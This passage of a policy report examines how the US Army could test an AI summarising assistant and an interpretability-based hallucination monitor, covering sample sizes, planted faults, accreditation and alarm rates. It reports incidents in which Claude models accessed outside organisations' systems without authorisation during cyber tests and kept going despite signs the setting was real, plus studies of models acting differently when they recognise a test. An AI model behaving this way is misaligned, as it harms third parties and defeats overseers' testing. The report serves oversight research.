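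The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from this awareness, harmful actions became more likely in some cases. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. Testers therefore can't assume they know whether awareness has spoiled a result.

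### Models that took a real setting for a test

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic had reported the first three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task.

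The main evidence came from a session with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the session, by itself, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly said so following only 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic then replayed one moment from the session with stronger signs that the setting was real. The model wrote that the setting might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it continued about as often as before. It stopped only when given an unambiguous statement that the system was real.

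Ordinary trials would rarely have exposed this behaviour. The first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so someone reading 300 runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of finding one of the six. Four of the six were repeats of the same test and affected the same company, so they were not independent. Yet when Anthropic later simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Still, the behaviour was rare in the original tests largely because those tests rarely created the conditions for it.

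Another model in the incidents eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have had a 94% chance of stopping within 500 steps. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

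In the simulated runs, the models took harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The runs therefore can't show for certain what the models would do in a real setting. An Army tester would have the same difficulty, because any test safe enough to run is itself an exercise. Units use much the same software in exercises and operations, so a model might mistake an operation for an exercise.

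### How internal evidence could help

Interpretability could make trials more informative by showing that the assistant relies on the same internal mechanism in tests and in use. If the assistant checks each sentence against the source reports in the same way in both, good test results are a better guide to its performance in the field. No one seems to have published a demonstration of this for a commercial model in military use. Circuit tracing would be a slow way to demonstrate it because it covers one prompt at a time.

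Internal evidence can also show that a model recognises a test, which is its best demonstrated use. Heidari and colleagues' probes found a difference that the models almost never mentioned. In a 2025 experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. That model had a planted fault, but Anthropic did similar work on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. Testers could run such a probe in both the exercise and the field and compare the scores, but they would have to make sure that the probe wasn't just responding to differences in how the two sets of reports were formatted.

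The September assessment shows how uncertain such readings can be. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, but in 44 of those cases, a natural-language autoencoder described the surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down, because the tool can produce false descriptions.

Testers could also use the monitor's scores to choose trials, as they could to choose which statements to check during development. In Anthropic's search of Claude transcripts before the September release, internal evidence led reviewers to suspicious passages, but there seems to be no good measure of how many trials this saves. Testers would still need a random sample to use the 3/n formula.

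### The case for relying on mission trials

A tester could reasonably give little weight to all this. A commander needs to know whether the assistant misleads the staff, and a trial measures that directly, even if no one understands the model. The trial also includes the analysts, the network and the deadline, which an explanation of the model's internals leaves out.

Explanations can also be plausible and wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often preceded sudden death. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but a large trial found that patients taking either of two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Interpretability has a shorter record than cardiology, and in its investigation Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results, because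 researchers have more experience judging written reasoning and answers.

This argument is convincing for any failure common enough to appear in a trial. The exercise showed that the monitor made analysts less careful, which nobody could have learned by studying the probe. But if a failure happens once in 10,000 summaries, the commander will probably have no trial results about it. The commander then has to choose between relying on imperfect internal evidence and assuming that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

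### Combining trials with internal evidence

The value of internal evidence depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the assistant is either sound and never makes the serious error, or faulty and makes it in 1% of summaries. Before testing, the testers think both are equally likely, so the odds of faulty to sound are 1 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies these odds by its probability if the assistant is faulty, divided by its probability if the assistant is sound. A clean summary has a probability of 0.99 if the assistant is faulty and 1 if it is sound, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.99. After 300 clean summaries, the odds are 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and the chance that the assistant is faulty is just under 5%. To get that chance down to 1%, the testers need 458 clean summaries.

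Now suppose the laboratory examines the model's internals and finds no fault. Its check correctly clears 90% of sound models and wrongly clears a share m of faulty ones. The odds after the check and n clean summaries are:

(m / 0.9) × 0.99^n

| Faulty models the check misses (m) | Clean summaries needed |
|---|---|
| No check | 458 |
| 10% | 239 |
| 50% | 399 |
| 90% | 458 |

A check that misses 10% of faulty models saves almost half of the 458 trials, while one that misses 90% saves none, because it clears sound and faulty models equally often. If nobody has measured the miss rate, m, testers don't know which row applies, and cautious ones have to run all 458 trials. They could treat every value of m as equally likely, which gives the same answer as a miss rate of 50%, but they would then be skipping 59 trials based on a guess.

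Testers don't need to know the check's miss rate, m, exactly, because an upper limit is enough. If the check catches the fault in each of 30 independently chosen faulty models, the 3/n formula puts that limit at about 10%, provided those faults resemble the ones the Army is worried about.

A reliable check would help most with rare failures. If a faulty assistant made the error once in 10,000 summaries, a check with m at 10% would reduce the number of trials needed from about 46,000 to about 24,000. But m would probably be harder to measure, because a fault that so rarely causes errors may give the check less to detect.

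The calculation also assumes that errors in the check are independent of errors in the trials. If the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, and the laboratory has examined its internals only during those trials, both results could be misleading for the same reason.

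## The evidence a test authority would need

No published US standard appears to accredit an interpretability method as evidence for approving a military system. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 comes closest. It directs operational testers to evaluate how interpretable a system is, but it does not approve any particular method for doing so, and it leaves generative AI for a later update.

That was still the case in early December 2026, as far as public documents show. The Defense Acquisition University's log of acquisition policies seems to contain no newer AI test manual up to April. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) also found no joint standard for judging such evidence. Each service's testers decide for themselves which statistics are valid and how large a sample must be. If the Air Force certified an AI tool that predicts engine faults, the Navy could test a similar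 tool for ship turbines from scratch, without reading the Air Force's evidence.

An unpublished standard could exist. The June presidential memorandum gave agencies until 3 October to submit standard test methods, and the operational test office no longer publishes its reports. But a test authority that wanted a standard today would probably have to assemble one from Pentagon rules for other tools, research on planted faults and ordinary scientific practice. Seven requirements seem reasonable, though no authority has adopted them as a set.

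### Accreditation of models and simulations

The Pentagon has long dealt with a similar problem. Testers can't afford to fire hundreds of missiles, so they simulate many of the shots, and someone has to decide whether to trust the simulation. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) bases that decision, called accreditation, on two checks. Verification confirms that the simulation matches its developer's description, and validation measures how accurately it represents the real world for its intended purpose.

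The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the procedure for operational tests:

1. The operational test agency writes an accreditation plan at the start. It includes the acceptance criteria and the amount of uncertainty the agency will tolerate.
2. The tool's manager describes the version, its assumptions and limits, and the conditions in which the team will check it.
3. The team justifies the amount of data in advance, for instance with a power analysis, which estimates the smallest sample that could show a given effect.
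4. The team compares the tool's results with live data. It may not use data that the developers used to create, fit or train the tool.
5. The agency accredits the tool for the intended use and the conditions that the evidence covers, or refuses.

This sequence prevents anyone from setting the acceptance criteria after seeing the results. The operational test office also reviews the validation plans for programs on its oversight list and must receive them at least 30 days beforehand. The two central test offices give further advice in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025).

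The manual covers digital representations, such as a simulated missile, that stand in for required live data. A probe takes measurements from a real model, so the manual doesn't clearly apply to the invented monitor. If testers used the monitor to score trial summaries, it would fall under the separate rule that test agencies must accredit their automated tools. An agency could still sensibly borrow the five steps.

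The manual lets testers use physical laws to extend results to conditions where they have no live data, as long as they state the uncertainty. This part of the template doesn't carry over to probes, because no comparable law predicts how a probe will behave on an unfamiliar kind of report.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) add a way to organise the evidence. They come from the Pentagon's AI office, the nonprofit MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

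| Requirement | Source | Test for the invented monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A precise claim | "Specific intended use" in the Department of Defense modelling instruction | Name the reports, users, versions and kinds of error |
| Known ground truth | Live data in the Department of Defense accreditation manual, and research on planted faults | Use statements that test staff know to be unsupported |
| Measured misses and false alarms | Precision and recall in the Department of Defense AI test manual | Count both at the threshold the Army will use |
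| Performance in unfamiliar conditions and under attack | Independent test data and survivability tests in the AI test manual | Include new abbreviations, heavy fighting and deliberately misleading reports |
| Agreement between independent teams | Scientific practice | Have two teams score the same statements separately |
| Validity after model changes | The version record in the modelling instruction, and revalidation in Kapusta and colleagues | Repeat the test on each new version |
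| Better decisions by users | Measures of people working with machines in the AI test manual | Compare analysts with and without the monitor |

### A precise claim

"The monitor detects hallucinations" is too vague to test. Under the modelling instruction, a statement of intended use covers the class of problem, how people will apply the tool and what kind of output it gives. For the monitor, a testable claim might read as follows:

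In daily summaries of English-language Army reports, the monitor flags more than 90% of unsupported statements about location, movement or casualties, and raises an average of no more than two false alarms per summary. These figures are for a threshold of 0.71 and the language model version named in the test plan.

This claim leaves out a lot, including reports in other languages and errors of emphasis. These limits are useful because an analyst who reads the claim knows where the monitor offers no help. The claim also covers only the monitor, so it would still hold if the assistant made twice as many errors next month and the monitor caught 90% of them.

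The 90% figure is a choice about risk. Since no AI system is free of risk, Kapusta and colleagues ask whether a system achieves its purpose without *unacceptable* risk. The Army, not the laboratory that measures how many errors get through, has to decide how many to accept.

### Planted faults and the 29-case test

Testers can count misses only if they know which statements are wrong. Planting unsupported statements is quicker than searching for them, because about 2% of statements in the hypothetical case are unsupported and testers would have to check 50 on average to find one.

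Suppose the testers plant 29 unsupported statements and the monitor flags them all. If it caught only 90% of such statements, the chance of a perfect score would be:

0.9^29 = 0.047

That is below 5%, so the result supports a claim of detection above 90% at 95% confidence. With 28 cases the chance would be 0.052, just above the 5% threshold. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n bound, but applied to missed errors instead of failed summaries.

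| Detection rate to support | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The testers have to set the number of cases and permitted misses before testing starts. If they keep adding cases after each miss until the miss rate is acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The cases must also be independent, because twenty-nine versions of the trucks at the bridge would provide little more evidence than one.

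Twenty-nine cases is the minimum, and many good monitors would fail that test. A monitor that catches 95% of errors would have only a 23% chance of a perfect score, and one that catches 99% would have a 75% chance. A test with about 180 cases and up to 11 permitted misses supports the same claim, and the 95% monitor would pass it about four times in five. A power analysis quantifies this trade-off between the size of the test and the chance of failing a good monitor.

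**Tests with planted faults may mislead.** The easiest way to plant a fault is to rewrite a sentence in a finished summary and have the model read the edited summary. But the monitor depends on the model's internal activity, which may differ between reading someone else's false sentence and writing its own. A monitor could therefore do well on the edited sentences and badly in use, or the reverse.

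Testers could instead retrain a copy of the model to make things up. But in the AuditBench experiments, the training method used to plant a behaviour strongly affected how often searchers found it, so the testers' choice of method could decide whether the monitor passes.

A better way is to induce the assistant to make its own mistakes. During developmental testing in the invented case, the assistant usually reported movement wrongly when the sentence about parked trucks was missing from a report. Testers could cut similar sentences from other reports and have the assistant summarize them normally. The resulting errors would be its own, but they would come only from causes the testers already knew about. Natural errors also include ones nobody would think to plant, such as dropping the word "probably" from a summary.

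More planted cases don't solve this. The accreditation manual distinguishes systematic uncertainty from statistical uncertainty, and only the statistical kind shrinks as samples accumulate. A difference between planted and natural faults is systematic, so 2,900 planted cases would give a very precise estimate for planted faults, not natural ones.

If the test relies on natural errors and the error rate is 2%, 1,450 statements would contain 29 errors on average. At two minutes per statement, analysts would need about 48 hours to check them all. Finding 180 errors would take 9,000 statements and 300 hours. Two analysts who could each spare 20 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks, which is too slow for the Pentagon's 30-day target but not unreasonable.

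Analysts also overlook errors. Suppose two of them check the same summaries separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. Together they have found 14, and a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they have probably missed about one. The estimate assumes all the errors are equally easy to find, but both analysts tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

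For common errors, the Army can use natural cases and needs planted ones mainly as a quick check. Planted cases are most valuable for rare and serious errors, such as an invented enemy attack, but testers have no natural cases of those errors to compare the planted ones with.

### False alarms, new conditions and attack

A monitor that flagged every statement would also catch all 29 planted faults, so testers must count false alarms at the same threshold. The AI test manual requires test strategies to include precision and recall. In the hypothetical 20-day exercise, the monitor flagged 12 of 16 unsupported statements, a recall of 75%. Of its 52 flags, 12 were correct, a precision of 23%.

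The other 40 flags averaged exactly two per summary, which is the limit in the claim. This doesn't show with any confidence that the true average is within the limit, because another 20 days could easily produce 50 flags.

Good results in one setting may not hold in another. The accreditation manual requires the validation plan to describe conditions the team won't vary, and a lack of live data for some conditions may prevent accreditation for those conditions. An agency could therefore accredit the monitor for routine reporting but withhold accreditation for periods of heavy fighting until it had data from such periods.

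In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) argues that universities and companies test language models less rigorously than military testing requires, and proposes an initial set of factors for testers to consider. For the assistant, these might include how long the reports are, how many contradict each other and whether they use unfamiliar abbreviations.

The number of tests rises quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and planting 29 cases in each would take 928 cases. Six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings with 174 cases. The AI test manual mentions this approach, called combinatorial testing. Testers who cover only pairs could miss a weakness that appears when three conditions coincide.

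An enemy deliberately chooses the conditions a system faces. The manual's rules on survivability already call for tests against poisoned data and attempts to deceive a system. Courtney wants testers to run such tests earlier as well, as a compulsory step before the model goes into the larger system. A percentage from such a test means little, because it depends on how hard the test team tried. A report would be more informative if it described how much time, skill and knowledge of the monitor the team had, and what the team achieved.

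### Independent teams and new versions

A laboratory that built a monitor knows some details about running it that aren't in the manual. If a second team can't get similar results by following the manual, a test agency shouldn't rely on the method.

Simple agreement is a poor measure here because most statements are sound. Two teams might each flag 52 of 800 statements, with 30 in common. They agree on the 30 that both flag and the 726 that neither flags, which is 94.5% of the total. But teams that flagged 52 statements each at random would still agree on about 87.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

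κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.945 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.55

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.55 would be a warning that the results depend too much on who carries out the procedure. A high score would not prove that the teams were right, since they could make the same errors, especially if both trained their probes on the laboratory's examples.

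This requirement has the weakest official basis of the seven. Meeting it would cost extra and take a second group of people who understand probes. That is hardly worthwhile for a diagnostic aid, but if several services might use a tool to approve systems, it would give the Navy a reason to trust a result from the Army.

A test result applies only to the version tested. The modelling instruction requires records to identify the version of the tool and its data, and Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on revalidation, periodically or after certain events. The monitor's record should give the language model version, the probe version and the threshold. If any of these changes, the old 29 cases no longer support the claim. The testers can run the same kind of test again, but they need new cases if the laboratory has seen the old ones.

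### Better decisions by users

A monitor could meet every requirement described so far and still have no effect on the mission's outcome. The hypothetical exercise was too short to show whether the monitor affected it.

Testers would need about 710 decisions with the monitor and 710 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level. If each team made three decisions a day, the exercise would last about eight months. Detecting an improvement to 90% would take about 160 decisions of each kind, or a little under eight weeks. These figures assume the two sets of decisions are independent. Giving both teams the same problems could reduce the numbers somewhat.

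Few programs could run an exercise for that long, so a test agency might accept an intermediate measure, such as the number of false statements that reach the commander. With the monitor, analysts caught ten of the 16 errors instead of five. Even that difference would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the monitor did nothing, and the analysts with the monitor also spent longer on each summary. The result is a good reason for the Army to run a longer test with equal reading time.

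### From diagnostic aid to sole basis

Under the modelling instruction, the effort put into validation depends on how important and risky the decision is. The same monitor could therefore need almost no formal evidence for one use and an impractical amount for another.

| Use of the monitor | If the monitor is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic aid for engineers | An experiment soon exposes the mistake | A record of useful and useless suggestions |
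| Supporting evidence, alongside mission trials and human readers | Testers may run too few trials or overlook a kind of error | A precise claim, measured error rates, independent data and accreditation for this use |
| Sole basis for approval | Nobody may notice until the system causes harm | All seven requirements, with far larger samples and a second team |

The invented monitor could easily be the engineers' aid and might become supporting evidence. As the sole basis for approval it would fail, and simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine that the contractor delivers a new version of the assistant, the monitor flags 52 of 800 statements, and no one reads the rest. Some flags are real errors and some are false alarms, so the testers have to estimate the error rate like this:

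error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The share flagged is 6.5%. The exercise had 40 false alarms among 784 supported statements, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 3.8% to 6.9%. Assuming the same 75% detection rate as in the exercise, a false-alarm rate of 3.8% would mean the new version's error rate is also about 3.8%. At 6.9%, false alarms could account for all the flags, and the error rate could be zero. The Army therefore couldn't tell whether the new version makes no errors or has nearly twice the error rate of its predecessor.

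Showing that a check rarely misses faults takes even more evidence. Testers might start with a 50% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault and want that chance to be 1% once the model passes an internal check, with no other evidence. If the check clears 90% of sound models, it must miss no more than about 0.9% of faulty ones. To support that miss rate at 95% confidence, the check would have to catch the fault in all of about 330 independently chosen faulty models, far more than the 56 models in AuditBench.

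The law on operational testing already bars approval of major programs on this basis alone, but the test agency would need to refuse a similar request for the assistant because the evidence is insufficient.

### An assurance case for the monitor

Testers can collect results without explaining why they justify a decision. An assurance case provides that explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. They treat explainability as one way to control risk, because users who understand an output may be able to avoid a mishap.

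The top-level claim in a short case for the invented monitor might be that trained analysts who use it remove more unsupported statements from the daily summary and still deliver the summary in time for the morning briefing.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags more than 90% of the unsupported statements that matter | It caught 29 of 29 planted faults |
| False alarms leave analysts enough time | It raised an average of two a day |
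| Analysts act on the flags | They caught ten of 16 errors with the monitor and five without it |
| The unit runs the versions that the Army tested | The log records both version numbers |
| Analysts notice if the monitor stops | They saw the status light go out during a test |

The weakest part of the evidence is an assumption missing from the table, that planted faults resemble natural ones. The exercise casts doubt on this assumption because the monitor caught only 12 of 16 natural errors. If its detection rate for natural errors were 90%, it would catch so few only about 7% of the time. During development it caught 42 of 60 false statements about movement, which would be almost impossible at that rate. The contractor has since repaired two causes of those errors, so that result is less relevant to the current version. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the planted faults were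 too easy to catch.

The monitor caught 12 of the 16 natural errors, which at 95% confidence shows only that it catches more than about half of such errors. A critic could now replace the 90% claim with this weaker one.

In the exercise, the analysts with the monitor found none of the four errors it had missed. This also contradicts an argument the laboratory might make, that catching half the errors is still useful because analysts read the summaries too and will catch some of the rest. The false alarms also left the analysts too little time, since four of the 20 summaries were late.

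The test agency should reject the case on this evidence. It could let the unit continue a supervised trial in which analysts must also read unflagged statements, and the laboratory could resubmit after testing the monitor on more naturally occurring errors and reducing its false alarms. If the agency had seen only the perfect score on planted faults, it might well have approved the monitor.

### Britain's experience with safety cases

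Britain's Ministry of Defence has used arguments of this kind for much longer. Its safety-management standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires a contractor to produce a safety case, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to the contractor, so a contractor could include a probe's results if it could justify them. The assurance case that Kapusta and colleagues propose is broader, because it also covers whether the system achieves its purpose.

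In November 2024, the ministry added a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers an AI system's whole life and makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI in their parts of the ministry. A British program manager can therefore work from a defence-wide directive and an established form of argument. But neither document appears to accredit a particular interpretability method, so a British assessor would face the same questions about planted faults and sample sizes as an American one.

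Britain has also learned how a safety case can go wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's maker, BAE Systems, had prepared its safety case with the ministry's Nimrod team. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

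Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved work it hadn't properly checked. He recommended shorter documents that a system's operators can understand, and suggested the name "risk case" to keep them focused on what could go wrong.

An AI assistant could acquire the same kind of reputation much faster. After six months without a known disaster, an Army unit might regard its summaries as reliable, even though nobody had counted the false statements in them. A contractor writing an assurance case at that point has little reason to look for evidence against it. The table for the invented monitor would have passed a completeness check because every step had some evidence beside it. A test agency can reduce this risk by paying someone outside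 the program to attack the case and by recording in advance which results would make it withdraw approval.

### Who could set a US standard

The operational test office (DOT&E) has the best claim to decide what counts as evidence in an operational test. It is legally independent of the acquisition programs, and it wrote the accreditation manual and Manual 5000.101. Its *2025 Annual Report* states that test policy, facilities and staff must keep pace with AI. But after the office's staff cuts, writing a standard for probes would compete with its existing programs for experts it may not have.

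**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a long record of writing technical standards. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has issued guidance on making AI benchmark results statistically valid. The center could write a good procedure for tests with planted faults, and companies might adopt it for civilian products too. But the center has no authority to decide whether an Army system is ready for the field, and it would need access to classified reports to test the procedure on realistic material.

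**The AI assessment team** has the clearest order from Congress. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

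| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team |

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it established the team. The law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, so their members may know more than the public. Courtney points out that a framework due in June 2027 will arrive too late for the AI projects the Pentagon began in early 2026.

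The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office is now the Super Intelligence Office, leads the team. Its other members represent chief AI officers, information officers, acquisition executives and the under secretary for research and engineering. The law doesn't name the operational test office or the services' test agencies as members, although the Secretary may add them. The leader's main job is to speed up the use of AI, and without the test organizations, the team could write a framework that independent testers don't accept.

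The law may also not cover the hypothetical assistant, because a major AI system must have at least 500 users a year and one intelligence unit won't reach that number. The team's guidelines for evaluating new models could still apply, and the review would then depend heavily on how the Army classified the assistant. Under a scheme Courtney proposes, it could get automated certification within 72 hours as a tool that summarises documents, or a 15-day review by other services as an aid to intelligence analysis.

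Two other routes are possible. Lawfare reports that section 6603 of the same act directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, and an Army intelligence unit might be able to use one of those standards. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft for the next defense act, lists a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If that framework remains in the bill after negotiations with the Senate, it could overlap with the assessment framework.

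No organization should both write the standard and judge systems against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this argument about a different policy, Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes using federally funded research centers such as Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor takes time, but these centers already work for the Pentagon.

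A similar division of labor would suit interpretability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could publish the test procedure, a research center could run it, and the operational test office could decide how much weight to give the results. Section 1533 allows this, because the framework must include procedures for using assessments from other agencies. Until such an arrangement exists, the Army Test and Evaluation Command would have to write its own criteria for the monitor, and the Navy would not be bound by them.

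## Monitoring and retesting after the system is fielded

Suppose the monitor in our hypothetical example eventually passes its tests and the Army fields it with the assistant. Test staff know which statements are false during an exercise, but once the system is in service, someone has to determine whether each statement is false while the model, the reports and the analysts keep changing.

### One alarm, step by step

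At 05:40 the assistant writes that trucks are crossing a bridge, and the monitor scores the sentence 0.78. Producing that score takes more engineering than in the laboratory, because a server running a commercial model processes many users' requests together. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a software library that keeps each request's activity separate, so an error in one unit's summary doesn't raise an alarm in another's. The library can stop the model or just log the result.

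No public Pentagon rule appears to say who decides what after such an alarm, so the program would have to write its own. This is one reasonable arrangement:

| Step | What happens | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The server computes the score | The contractor runs the software but may not suppress a score |
| Threshold | The score exceeds 0.71, so the sentence gets a flag | The program manager sets the threshold, and the unit can't change it |
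| Review | An analyst opens the source and reads that the trucks were standing near the bridge | The analyst on duty |
| Intervention | The analyst corrects the sentence | The analyst for one sentence, the unit's senior intelligence officer for holding a summary or switching the assistant off |
| Record | The log keeps the source, score, model version and correction | The program office, which owns the log |
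| Return to service | The summary goes to the commander | The analyst after a correction, the program manager after a shutdown |

Switching the assistant off should be easier than switching it back on, because a unit that has gone two days without summaries will be tempted to assume the fault is gone.

If the unit loses its connection to the server, it gets no summary and the analysts read the reports themselves. If the summaries arrive without the monitor's scores, the software should treat that as a monitor failure and put a warning at the top of the page.

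On a busy morning, no analyst may be free to check flagged statements before the briefing. Most of them can go out in the summary with the unresolved flag in the margin. A flagged report of an enemy attack is harder to handle, because wrongly trusting or wrongly dismissing it could get people killed. The software could attach the source report to that sentence so that the commander's staff can check it. A system that acts, such as a vehicle, needs a safe state to fall back on. Kapusta and colleagues describe checking that an AI system fails safely as a critical challenge that goes beyond much conventional software testing.

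### Alarm rates when errors are rare

Suppose the Army later gives the assistant to 250 units, and each gets ten summaries a day. At 40 statements per summary, that makes 100,000 statements a day. Better models and repairs have reduced the unsupported ones to 10. The monitor detects 95% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 1% of supported ones:

errors caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

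share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Each unit would have about four false alarms a day and one real alarm every 26 days. Checking them would take the Army about 76 hours a day if each alarm took four to five minutes, as it did for analysts in the exercise. This monitor is much more accurate than the one in the exercise, where 23% of alarms were correct, but a smaller share of its alarms would be correct because the errors are 200 times rarer.

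False alarms also add up within a summary. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the false-alarm rate for one check. For a summary with 40 statements and a rate of 1%, the chance is 33%. If the software held every flagged summary for review, false alarms alone would cause it to hold about a third of all summaries of that length.

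The 95% detection rate is optimistic. Gao tested two monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught only 64% and 72% of cases. A third monitor, with an AUC of 0.92, caught none of 38 cases at its 5% threshold.

The Army could raise the threshold or have a second model compare each flagged statement with its sources. Suppose the higher threshold reduces the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, and the second model confirms 90% of real errors but also wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

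| Arrangement | Errors caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 76 hours |
| Higher threshold | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% | 8 hours |
| Second model | 8.6 | 50 | 15% | 4 hours |
| Both | 6.3 | 5 | 56% | Under 1 hour |

When the laboratory chose the threshold, it assumed that a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless check. If that is right, the monitor alone does more harm than good, because its 9.5 catches are worth 190 needless checks and it causes 1,000. The other three arrangements are worthwhile. If a missed error were 200 times as bad, the second model without the higher threshold would be best.

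Setting a higher threshold also takes more data. Under the 3/n limit, it takes about 3,000 independent clean cases to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 clean cases, too few to show that the rate is below even 10%.

The second model takes computing time and adds some delay, and it can't catch errors that the probe never flagged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a related design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a larger model. Passing on 8% of cases gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also report a combination that beat the larger model at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

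### Why a probe may fail on the next version

A probe applies fixed weights to numbers that one model produces. A new version of the model produces different numbers, so the probe may no longer rank unsupported statements above supported ones. Even if the ranking holds, all the scores may have shifted, which leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a supported statement has a total of 0.6 before the sigmoid, which gives a score of 0.65, too low to be flagged. If the new version adds 0.5 to every total, the score rises to 0.75 and the statement is flagged. The AUC stays the same because the order of the statements hasn't changed.

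Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in small open models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied each probe and its threshold unchanged to the model's next version. When the Mistral base model became a chat model, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, detection fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases.

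In the Army's case, the first kind of change would produce about 15,000 false alarms a day, and everyone would notice. The second would be harder to spot. The monitor would catch fewer than five of the ten errors, but false alarms would fall to about 55 a day. Analysts would welcome the drop and might well conclude that the new model was better.

Shire and Kim studied 18 combinations of update and dataset. False alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In one group of nine, the updates were mostly to models that could already follow instructions, which is closer to the Army's situation. False alarms changed that much in only three of those nine. The other nine also differed in data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

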